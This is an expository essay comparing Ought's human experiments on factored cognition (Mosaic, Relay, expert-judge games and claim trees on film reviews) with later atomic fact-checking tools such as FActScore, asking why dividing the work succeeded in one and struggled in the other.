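# Why atomic fact-checking worked where factored question-answering experiments struggled

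## The two research programmes and the question between them

Factored cognition means doing a complex thinking task by dividing it among workers who each see only a small part of it. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried this with human participants, who worked piece by piece on reading comprehension questions, programming puzzles and arguments about film reviews. The work went slowly, and people's judgments of the pieces varied too much to rely on. From 2023, researchers built software that looks very similar to measure how often language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) state falsehoods. The software splits a long text into single facts, checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia and combines the verdicts. This is now a standard way to measure factual accuracy.

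Both programmes divide the work, so division alone cannot explain their different outcomes. The explanation matters to anyone who hopes to supervise advanced AI systems by splitting up the job.

### Why researchers wanted to divide thinking

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an introduction to the project, starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. There are many of these, but a question about supersymmetric field theory is not one of them if the person has never studied the subject. Ought then imagines that the person can delegate up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to copies of themselves. Each copy is equally able and motivated and has its own 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer comes back immediately. Ought called this a one-step amplification. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer holds 10,000 workers and the third a million,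 but nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a structure could do and what, if anything, it could not. The copies are imaginary, but real workers face the same restriction, because each must make a small contribution that is mostly free of context, without knowing the larger problem.

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, had two uses for this. One was to produce training data for iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme Paul Christiano had proposed. In this scheme, people answer questions through small explicit steps, a model learns to imitate them, many copies of the model work together on harder questions, and the next model learns from the results. This requires thinking in a form that a machine can copy, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get it was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow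 contexts.

The other use was supervision. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which are useful only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A system that knows more than its raters can give wrong answers that look right to them. Ought described its 2019 experiments as a study of how a weak human judge can supervise experts with more knowledge and more time. It created the gap artificially by letting the experts read a text that the judge could not.

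By 2026 the gap had become less artificial. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) observes that human overseers have to evaluate longer and more complex outputs with every new generation of models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) is concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. An example is deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. One remedy the paper considers is to break such a task into subtasks that people can judge more easily, then combine those judgements. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) still describes decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight, meaning methods that extend human supervision to systems people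 can no longer easily judge unaided.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

These plans assume that people or machines can divide hard, open-ended thinking in this way without losing much quality, an assumption called the factored cognition hypothesis. It is contentious mainly because the thinking is hard and open-ended, since nobody doubts that long multiplication splits into small steps. In 2018 Ought reported that its engineer Derek Elkins had demonstrated something much more general, using a question-answering program that stores human answers and reuses them. Once a person had worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the program could evaluate all further expressions without help. So whatever a computer program can work out, a tree of workers can in principle work out too. It is uncertain whether people can find a program for a question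 like whether a critic admired a film.

A test has to fix the questions, the limit on each worker and the standard of comparison. Suppose a capable person who can see all the material answers a share *F* of the questions correctly, and a group whose members each see at most *c* characters answers a share *D*(*c*). The hypothesis holds for those questions if *F* − *D*(*c*) stays small when *c* is far below the length of the material. The hypothesis becomes interesting if the difference also stays small as the questions get harder. The group is allowed far more total time than the single person, because the plan was always for fast machines to replace the workers eventually.

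*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series of essays that define the hypothesis more formally, in two versions. The version for debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, is that for every question there exists a tree of statements leading to the correct answer, in which each statement follows from those below it and the judge can verify every statement at the bottom. The version for iterated amplification requires an idealised tree of people, each able to consult further people, to return the correct answer to every question. This version is more demanding because the people must find a good way to split the question themselves, whereas in debate the debaters supply it.

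Experiments in which participants devise their own splits test something close to the more demanding version. When a group fails, the question may have no good split, or it may have one that nobody found. Ought called its 2018 experiments exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence either way.

### Dividing the answer and dividing the check

Ought explained its two kinds of experiment with a toy problem about the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation, workers divide the job of producing an answer. A participant gets the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and returns a list. In factored evaluation, workers divide the job of checking existing answers. A participant sees two candidate answers to the same question and chooses the better one. The distinction hardly matters for one sentence, but writing a long report and checking it take very different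 amounts of work.

In March 2019 Ought moved its experiments from generating answers to evaluating them. It reasoned that if experts or trained systems can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding those answers out of small pieces. Checking is also often easier than producing; for example, checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one. A third reason was that developers can turn a judgment of which of two outputs is better into a reward for training, while a worked example shows what a good output looks like but not how bad a near miss is.

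Atomic fact-checking uses a procedure called decompose-then-verify, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant framework for checking long model-written text. A language model, the decomposer, rewrites a sentence *S* as subclaims *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ. Ideally each is an atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information and that someone can check by itself. For each subclaim *c*ᵢ, a retrieval module queries Wikipedia or a web search engine and returns passages *E*ᵢ. A verifier, usually another model, reads *c*ᵢ with *E*ᵢ and labels the subclaim supported or not supported. A fixed rule then turns the labels into a result for the whole. The averaging rule takes the share of subclaims that are supported, while the weakest-link rule accepts the whole only if every subclaim is supported. *ElementCheck*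 (2026) describes the same broad sequence in SAFE, VeriScore and similar tools. In Ought's terms, atomic fact-checking is a form of factored evaluation, because the text already exists, the verifier judges one fragment of it at a time, and a rule combines the verdicts into an overall judgement.

### What "worked" and "struggled" mean

These descriptions of the two programmes rest on different measures. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had human annotators determine what share of the facts in a set of machine-written biographies Wikipedia supports. They then had an automated system estimate the same share. The difference between the two figures is the score error, and by this measure a method works when that error is small.

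An automated verifier's score can have a small error even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose annotators find that 600 of 1,000 facts are supported, and the verifier rejects 100 of those but accepts 100 unsupported ones. Both scores are 60%, so the score error is zero even though a fifth of the verifier's verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is imperfect on individual facts.

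Ought needed correct verdicts on whole claims and whole questions. In its work on arguments, Ought (2020) accepted a claim only if judges found every step in its support likely to be valid, and compared that single yes or no with an expert's opinion. If the judges wrongly rejected one sound step, they rejected a true claim, and wrongly accepting another step in the same argument could not offset the error. In the experiments where a malicious expert tried to mislead the judge, Ought wanted the judge to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a strong opponent. Fact-checking tools mostly have the easier task of checking a language model that makes mistakes without trying to deceive anyone, and Min and colleagues caution that their method may not suit human-written text with deliberate or implicit deception. Ought's programme struggled in the sense that it did not settle whole questions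 and claims reliably, and needed a great deal of time to settle them at all.

The two programmes also differed, less obviously, in where their correct answers came from. Ought's expert had read the entire review. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled each biography fact by fact after other annotators had split it, so the human labels and the automated system relied on much the same division. Close agreement between them shows that software can stand in for a person who checks separate facts. It can't show whether the division lost anything, which is the question behind the factored cognition hypothesis, because most of any loss would affect both.

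### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The difference may lie in the structure of the task. Magomere and colleagues want a decomposition in which the sentence entails every subclaim and the subclaims together cover every checkable fact in the sentence. When both conditions hold, a reader who has verified every subclaim has verified all the checkable content of the sentence. Ought split arguments into claim trees, in which quotations support subclaims and subclaims support a main claim. Verifying the subclaims of an argument is not enough, because somebody still has to judge whether they make the main claim likely.

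Bowkis and colleagues raise the same difficulty for scalable oversight in general. Some subtasks of a fuzzy task will themselves be fuzzy, and their answers may be probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, which makes them hard to recombine. They think decomposition is still useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how far that holds for alignment research. Shi and colleagues also leave open which tasks can be usefully decomposed. If task structure is the explanation, Min and colleagues were working on a task well suited to decomposition. They chose biographies because these consist of verifiable statements rather than debatable ones, and they say the method does not apply where the facts are nuanced or open-ended.

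Another possible explanation is that the models became more capable. In 2019 Ought ran its experiments mainly with people because it considered machine learning systems too weak for open-ended reasoning. Models had improved a great deal by 2023, so the idea may have been sound but too early. However, the people in Ought's experiments were not obviously weaker reasoners than the later software. One of the verifiers that Min and colleagues used had 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and it seems unlikely that it understood text better than an attentive adult. If ability explains the difference, it probably has to include qualities that people lack in this kind of work, such as applying the same standard to the ten-thousandth item as to the first, at almost no cost per item.

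The two programmes also differ in how evidence is found. In fact-checking, a retrieval system usually searches a large source and gives the verifier passages for the statement being checked. Ought's judges relied on quotations that other participants had chosen from a text the judges could not read in full. Splitting may therefore contribute little, and fact-checking may succeed because each verifier can read the relevant passage.

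These accounts come apart if an experimenter changes one factor and leaves the others alone. In their pure forms they predict the following:

| Only this changes | If task structure decides | If model ability decides | If search decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task, from separate facts to an argument | Accuracy falls sharply, even with a strong verifier and good search | Accuracy holds if the verifier is strong | Accuracy holds if the verifier can search the source |
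| The verifier, from a weaker to a stronger model | Facts go well with either; arguments stay hard | Accuracy rises sharply on both | Accuracy changes little while the passages stay the same |
| Search, from available to unavailable | Facts remain much easier than arguments | A strong verifier copes from memory | Fact-checking loses most of its accuracy |

The historical record alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the task, the workers, the access to evidence and the measure of success all changed between Ought's experiments and the fact-checking tools. These factors are also not fully separate, since how much search helps depends on the task. Search can settle where a person was born because one passage can state it, but no single passage may settle whether a critic's praise was ironic. If fact-checking gets worse without search, that shows search is necessary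 for checking facts. To show that a lack of search explains Ought's difficulties, someone would have to add search to an argument task and see the judgments improve.

A further comparison keeps the task, model and search the same but leaves the text whole. If a verifier that reads the whole text does as well as one that reads it fact by fact, then the success of atomic fact-checking is evidence about models and search, and lends little support to the factored cognition hypothesis.

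## Human experiments that divided the work of answering

In 2018 Ought built two web applications in which each member of a group worked on a small part of a question. Mosaic required participants to split a question into a tree of subquestions. In Relay, people worked on a problem one after another, each with a strict time limit, and could organise the work as they liked. Both were experiments in factored generation, and the groups left most questions unsolved in both.

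### Mosaic: reading questions split into trees

Participants in Mosaic saw one workspace at a time. Each workspace held a question, which they could answer or break into subquestions, and each subquestion opened a new workspace for somebody else. A scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace, spread the work evenly across the main questions, and made sure people finished subquestions before anyone returned to the question above them. Ought had expected a human manager to do this, but the job was harder than it had thought, and experiments with many users had to wait until software took over.

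Over two months, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including discussion. All but one used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The first six sessions limited participants' time, generally to 90 seconds per workspace.

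One person can answer a question of this kind in 5 to 10 minutes. Participants who divided the work took at least one to two hours, or roughly twelve times as long. If those hours are the combined working time of everyone involved, one reading question needed 40 to 80 turns of 90 seconds. The sessions were too short for that. In the second session, participants had an hour for five questions, so even ten people could spend at most two hours of combined work on each, and part of the hour went to discussing strategy. Across the sessions, participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more total time.

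The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic. A wrong answer might mean that dividing the work had lost something important, or only that somebody typed slowly. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each workspace could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. This is closer to the factored cognition hypothesis, which is about how little each worker sees.

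### Relay: one problem, ten minutes each

Relay used puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematics and a working program. A simple one asks how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of two or more positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor in the browser. After ten minutes the next player took over the notes and the code, and this continued until somebody computed the correct answer.

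Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours, and solved four of the problems. Only 25 problems received five or more attempts.

The result of four out of 40 is weaker evidence against the method than it may seem. The average problem got about seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, while a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Many chains therefore stopped before the group had spent as long as one person might have needed, although everyone expected the relay to be slower. Some still came close. On one puzzle, the players' answer after 13 attempts was off by 0.00000001.

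In the longest chain, forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that use every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made real progress, but one line of the code still contained a mistake when the last player finished, and that mistake probably kept them from getting the answer.

### Where the time went

Much of the overhead came from handing work over. If each worker has *t* minutes and spends *h* of them reading earlier work and writing for the next worker, a job that needs *W* minutes of productive work takes *W*/(*t* − *h*) workers and *Wt*/(*t* − *h*) minutes in total. With ten-minute turns and seven minutes of handover, a 45-minute job takes 15 people and two and a half hours. With 30-minute turns and the same handover, it takes just under an hour. If *h* reaches *t*, the job never finishes, however many people join. Handover sometimes took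 a whole turn in Relay, where one player would open ten pages of notes and need the full ten minutes to read them.

Good notes make *h* smaller. Players found it useful to restate the problem more simply, write tests for its parts, and keep a list that separated tasks ready to start from those that still needed to be made concrete. On one puzzle about primes, a player noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The next player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The hypothesis needs this kind of division, but it depended on an earlier player noticing that the task could be done separately.

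Relay also depended on players giving up some of their own progress to help a stranger. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this, and most players did not come back often. Mosaic had a steadier group, but its members still lacked agreed norms. For instance, a participant with a time budget for a whole branch could use all of it, or return what was left if more work seemed pointless. Participants wrote down proposed rules for such cases but had not settled on a set that they consistently followed.

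Inherited bugs were another problem. A programmer working alone has some idea which parts of the code they have tested, but a Relay player who takes over code from strangers has to trust it or spend some of their limited time checking it. Each new player in the 41-person chain added ten minutes but had to learn the program from scratch.

A twelvefold slowdown is compatible with the hypothesis, which allows the group far more total time than one person. An error that nobody can find in ten minutes is a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because adding people may never fix it. But the failure may have come from how the players worked, since tests written early for each part of the program might have exposed the faulty line.

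### Large trees and the use of oracles

A tree of questions grows quickly with depth. If every worker asks three subquestions, a tree with four levels below the main question has 121 workspaces, or about three hours of work at 90 seconds each. Two more levels bring it to 1,093 workspaces and about 27 hours. After a few experiments, Ought concluded that any task of interesting complexity would need an extremely large tree. In 2018 Ought had only a handful of volunteers for an hour a week.

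Its remedy was to add oracles, participants with unlimited time and all the background information. An oracle directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether dividing the work succeeds, and left the more informative ones to people under the normal limits. For example, experimenters learn nothing by making a group count the paragraphs in a passage piece by piece if everyone already agrees that the group could do it.

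Oracles make it possible to finish a tree, but they weaken the result. A right answer from the group shows that limited workers can answer the question only if they could also have handled every branch the oracles took over. Somebody has to judge in advance which branches can safely be given to an oracle. A branch that looks routine may contain the one step that needs the whole text, and an oracle who has read the whole text would answer it without anyone noticing that the step required it.

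### What the sessions can and cannot show

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, explained that the early Mosaic experiments were meant to produce feedback on the setup, which changed a lot from week to week. The seven sessions were therefore not repeated runs of one experiment. Participants already knew the research background. Stuhlmüller thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining the setup at any point and run it on a larger scale.

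Relay had no comparison group, because nobody measured how many of the puzzles these players could solve working alone. Skill at Project Euler also varies a great deal. Ought acknowledged that some participants could not have solved the problems alone, so a chain may have failed because its players lacked the skill rather than because the work was divided.

The four solved problems are ambiguous evidence too, because the players may not have divided the thinking on all of them. Relay limited each player's time, but every player could read the entire problem, so a strong player could ignore the notes and solve it alone. According to a second-hand account from one participant, the problems were usually solved this way. On at least one puzzle, however, the players quickly built on each other's work and reached the answer.

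In December 2018, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But their progress so far had depended on practice with this specific kind of question, and Ought suspected that it had not yet reached the core difficulty of factored cognition.

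In 2022, Ought said of its early experiments that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to divide it. When an experiment failed, Ought found it hard to tell whether the method did not work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. This fairly describes Mosaic and Relay, so we can't tell from either whether task structure, the workers' ability or access to information was to blame.

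### The objection from ordinary organisations

Some alignment researchers thought working life had already made it obvious that cognitive work is hard to divide. Companies have strong reasons to divide it well, and they can still do it very badly. Defenders of factored cognition usually argue that its workers would all be trying to help, unlike the staff of a bureaucracy. The sceptics replied that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and that organisations lack coordination and clear interfaces between jobs, which good intentions don't provide. Relay's results were much as the sceptics had expected.

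They worried more specifically about how knowledge is spread between people. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but together they will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also trained in law. Similarly, in engineering, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm or to drop a requirement the customer never needed. Someone who knows about the laser, the algorithm and the customer can see this, but a worker given only the laser question has no reason to look elsewhere.

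Both sides accepted that some work divides well, as it does in factories. The sceptics argued that if developers want to use division as their main way of supervising AI research, almost every problem in that research has to divide, and so does every subproblem, because a single one that doesn't could spoil the result. For the same reason, the success of a tool for checking biographies is only limited evidence that division would work for supervising AI research.

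One reply was that economists attribute many organisational failures to conflicting interests among members, and a tree made of copies of one helpful worker would have no such conflicts. The sceptics answered that startups of about 20 people still have plenty of coordination problems, even though their members mostly share a goal. Even with perfect goodwill, it takes effort to find out how much work a request will create for somebody else.

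Another reply was that each person in a group has to be taught the working method, so an elaborate method takes more training as the group grows. Developers who use one AI model for every worker need to teach it only once. Relay's players had almost no agreed method, and they might have done much better with one. The sceptics accepted this difference, but thought that if so much depends on it, researchers should already be testing prepared methods on people.

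The defenders' most far-reaching argument was that small groups without automation were never a fair test. If each worker can consult two others, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly 10³⁰. They thought it unreasonable to expect a few dozen people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they have not read, at least without techniques such as storing answers for reuse or automating common ways of splitting a question. Approaches that are too wasteful for a small group, such as trying a very large number of splits, might become practical at the larger scale.

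Before anyone played Relay, one defender predicted a slowdown of more than fiftyfold on a puzzle that asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. That meant over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. For an easier puzzle, the same defender thought it plausible that the fifth player would simply solve it and ignore the first four. Because sceptics and at least one defender expected much the same outcome, the result is weak evidence for either side.

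However, if failures by small groups do not count because the groups are too small, no affordable experiment with people can count against the hypothesis, and confidence in it has to come from somewhere else. The sceptics pointed out that organisations tend to get worse as they grow. The trend might reverse at 10³⁰ workers, but the size of the number is no reason to believe that it does.

The evidence from companies also has a weakness, because it is mostly about cost. A firm that can give a task to one person for a day has no reason to spread it over a hundred people in short turns, even if they would eventually get it right. A developer who has no other way to check an AI system's work might willingly pay for the hundred people. The laser example is harder to answer, because the divided group may miss the best solution, and paying for more workers doesn't help if none of them sees enough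 of the problem to think of it.

### Why Ought turned to checking answers

Large trees were one of the four reasons Ought gave for moving to factored evaluation in March 2019. Its remedy for them was to have oracles answer most branches, but somebody must then decide which branches to work through in full. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who wins by finding a branch where division fails. The participants would then mainly be testing an existing answer for weaknesses rather than building one, which is close to factored evaluation.

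The other three reasons were that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, that a judgment of which answer is better can serve as a training reward, and that there is no need to rebuild an answer an expert can already give. In particular, Ought wanted to be able to use machine learning systems trained in the ordinary way on whole tasks, as long as people could evaluate their output.

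Stuhlmüller described the change as a move from imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations, to reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Ought expected finished systems would probably combine generation and evaluation, and planned to test the combination later. Large trees remained a problem in its evaluation experiments.

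## Human experiments that divided the checking of an argument

After Ought moved to factored evaluation, experts who had read the whole text supplied the answers, and people who saw only a little of it decided which answers to believe. Ought first set this up as a game between a judge and two experts. In late 2019 it switched to fixed arguments of a few steps each, which let it measure how often the judges were right.

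### A judge between two experts

The main question in the game was what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about a short paragraph, and so could not read the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it each proposed an answer. Ought told one expert to be as accurate and honest as possible, as Stuhlmüller explained in a 2019 talk. It told the other to trick the judge with an answer that seemed plausible but that anyone who read the whole review would see was clearly wrong.

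Before choosing, the judge could ask up to six follow-up questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge then had to decide which of the two answers was honest, with the same reading limit and right to ask questions. This continued until a judge chose an answer without asking more questions. The experts could not lie about a quotation's words or its position in the text, so the judges could always rely on those.

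Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method on a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge must decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert answers that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. When asked for an argument, an expert points out that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. Further down the tree, a judge must decide whether the programme's makers doubted that a full-scale version would work. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, while the other quotes one about the makers building a small boat but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. A judge who knows nothing about the subject can see which passage answers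 the question.

The questioning works in this example because a single passage settles the last question. A critic's opinion of an album can be harder to determine, since the critic may praise the record in one paragraph and qualify that praise in another.

### Strategies that did not emerge

Ought had far more labour than in 2018. It reported that by October 2019 more than 60 people were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments. Ought had expected good ways of questioning to emerge on their own as people tried to win. Some interesting tactics appeared, but many depended on the game's particular rules or on the habits of Pitchfork reviewers, and Ought wanted strategies that would also work on other open-ended questions. It concluded that a few people would have to spend concentrated time on the problem, and that a background in probability and logic would help.

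One participant's strategy was to split each answer into claims and have the experts give evidence for each one, which is close to what fact-checking software later did. Another strategy was to ask the experts for probabilities, including which parts of each answer were likely to be misleading. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use, and then following it. Saunders also proposed that the experts write a complete argument in a standard format at the start, so that the judges only had to check it. Ought did not think any of these strategies was sufficient by itself.

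The trees also grew too large, as they had when participants were producing answers. In an extreme case, one tree ran for more than two months without reaching a decision on the main question. It had 42 subquestions, and 22 people worked on its 195 assignments. The rules made such growth easy. If the first judge asks six questions and each of the six judges below asks six more, the tree has 42 subquestions, and another full round brings it to 258.

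Ought could not tell whether a strategy worked if the trees were never finished. It therefore introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path through the tree and defer to each other's answers everywhere else. The tree then grows by one question per level. However, the outcome depends on whether the experts choose the branch that would settle their dispute.

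Careless mistakes were a separate problem. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, and one such mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought began looking into giving the same subtask to several people and having them vote.

In its October 2019 update, Ought did not report how often judges chose the honest answer, and acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably on these questions. This is only weak evidence against the factored cognition hypothesis, because the judges had no agreed procedure and at least one large tree never produced a result. It does show that clear rules and feedback about who won were not enough to produce a good procedure. Ought decided to have its own staff devise the strategies and test them in smaller increments, starting with single-layer trees.

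### Claim trees about film reviews

The next experiment dropped the questioning. An expert read a randomly chosen film review and wrote a main claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree supporting it, even if it was false. A second expert read the same review and added rebuttals, which could only be quotations chosen to show that a claim had no support in the text or that a supporting quotation was out of context.

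Each judge saw only one step of the tree. At the top, a judge read the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, assumed that all the subclaims were true, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true. Lower down, a judge read one subclaim with the quotations for and against it and estimated how likely it was to be true. Each judge gave a percentage and a written explanation. Under the weakest-link rule, the main claim passed only if every step passed.

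Ought prepared each tree in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the main claim alone. At depth 1, they saw the main claim with quotations for and against it, which counted as one step. At depth 2, subclaims connected the main claim to the quotations, and trees averaged 4.2 steps. Ought built 51 trees and analyzed only the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

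### How often the judges were right

Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 trees. So any success judges had with the trees came from the evidence in them, with little help from general knowledge about films.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth it looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The best settings gave these results, with the figures for depths 0 and 1 covering all 51 trees:

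| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The accuracy of 0.55 at depth 0 means very little, because rejecting every claim would score 0.51. At depth 2 the judges accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The increase from 0.65 at depth 1 to 0.69 at depth 2 is too small to interpret, because with about 50 trees each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.07. The judges at the top of a depth-2 tree could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for a depth-1 judge, although some of the extra characters were template text. Ought concluded that its results did not show whether the two depths differed.

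A more serious weakness is that Ought chose the settings after it had seen the data. It had to combine several percentages for each step into one verdict, and it did this with a percentile and a threshold. Suppose five judges give a step 20%, 55%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The 25th percentile of these is 55%, so the step passes if the threshold is 50%. If Ought takes the median, 70%, and sets the threshold at 75%, the step fails. It also fails if Ought takes the 1st percentile, about 21%, with a threshold of 29%. These are the three settings that Ought compared at depth 2:

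| Percentile and threshold | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

None of these choices is unreasonable, but with two of them the method does only slightly better than rejecting everything. Ought had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but decided that the new setup was too different for that threshold to be useful.

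The 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, so with this setting a single very sceptical judge could make a claim fail. The lowest of many estimates also tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, and Ought did not control how many people judged each step. A step could therefore fail partly because more people had judged it.

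Such a harsh rule did best because the judges were too trusting and disagreed widely. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even for claims the expert had written to be false. Everybody found some of the true claims obviously true, but no false claim looked obviously false to everybody. When only one or two people in a group notice what is wrong with a step, the others' higher estimates outweigh theirs in the average.

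The judgments still contained some signal. Ought took the 25th percentile for each step and looked at the weakest step in each depth-2 tree. This figure was below 25% in nine of the trees for false claims and one of the trees for true claims. If such weak steps were unrelated to whether the claim was true, a split this lopsided in the expected direction would happen less than 1% of the time. Ought chose the 25% threshold after the fact, but the result supports its conclusion that judges who each see one step can identify some of the bad arguments.

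### The high-school activists

To find out why the judges went wrong, Ought examined the depth-2 trees using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It found that the judges had accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Ought did not name the film, but the phrases match Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's 2013 review of *The East*, a film about an undercover agent who joins an anarchist cell. In the review, both phrases are part of a complaint that the script falls back on a conservative cliché in which activism is only a quarrel with one's parents. "Kids" and "brats" describe the characters' immaturity, but a judge who sees only the quotations has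 good reason to think they refer to age.

A reader of the review has to work out the activists' ages from details in different places, because no sentence gives them. For example, the group's medic is a Stanford-trained former aid worker, and another member is its "den mother and expert hacker".

Ought found the same pattern in many claims and described it with probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the supporting quotation and *t* the full text, then

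*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim looks likely given the quotation but very unlikely given the whole text. To defeat the claim, the second expert must find a rebuttal *r* of at most 200 characters for which *P*(*S* | *q*, *r*) is also low. Sometimes a slightly longer quotation, perhaps 300 characters, would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was spread over the whole review, which might run to 5,000 characters.

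But a short rebuttal may have been possible in the activists example. The words identifying Doc as the team's medic and as a Stanford-trained former aid worker fit together in 200 characters. They would have shown the judge that at least one activist had left school long ago. The others could still have been teenagers, so this would have weakened the claim without refuting it. Ought listed three false claims that judges accepted and whose evidence was ambiguous or figurative. For two of them, it also blamed poorly chosen rebuttals.

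### Missing evidence and indirect evidence

The judges' most common mistake with false claims was overlooking that part of the claim had no evidence. This contributed to eight of the nine cases, as did steps that were too complex.

In one example, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims included statements that the reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. Together they sound convincing, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular. The second expert could not point out this gap, because no sentence in the review states that an argument is missing a piece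 of evidence.

The judges in this case could see the main claim and all the subclaims, and a careful reader can notice the gap without opening the review. In the case of the activists, the judges could not have known that "kids" was figurative unless somebody showed them more of the text. The two errors need different remedies, because more attentive judges might have caught the unsupported claim about China but could still have been misled about the activists.

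Six of the 12 true claims that the judges rejected had evidence that was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought gave the example of a paragraph about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with a racist in a nursing home, a driver who blows smoke into the traffic and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, although hardly any sentence does so alone.

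Mistakes by the people who built the trees also contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections. Some had written vague main claims, some had chosen quotations that did not clearly support the claim, and some had made a subclaim more specific than the argument required. Judges may rightly reject an overly specific subclaim and then also reject the true claim it was meant to support.

### Faults of the setup and faults of division

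Ought often listed several causes for the same tree, so its counts overstate how many errors any one cause explains. Of the six rejected true claims with ambiguous or indirect evidence, five also had a main claim of doubtful truth or a mistake in the tree, and indirect evidence was the only listed cause for the sixth. Of the nine accepted false claims, three had main claims that weren't necessarily false, and for five the only listed causes were overlooked gaps and complex steps. So only a handful of trees could show that dividing the work causes errors, and better rebuttals might have prevented some of those errors.

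The rule that rebuttals must be quotations is plainly a fault of this setup. If the second expert could have written "nothing here shows that the reviewer was glad about the political message", the judges would probably have seen the problem. Ought proposed allowing this by making each rebuttal a claim that has its own quotations and can itself be rebutted. Another fault unrelated to division is that some of the main claims were doubtful. A claim counted as true or false according to the expert who wrote it, and for eight of the 21 errors Ought later thought the claim's truth was unclear. Nobody measured how often a second person who had read the entire review would have agreed with the expert, so it is unknown how close to perfect the judges could have come.

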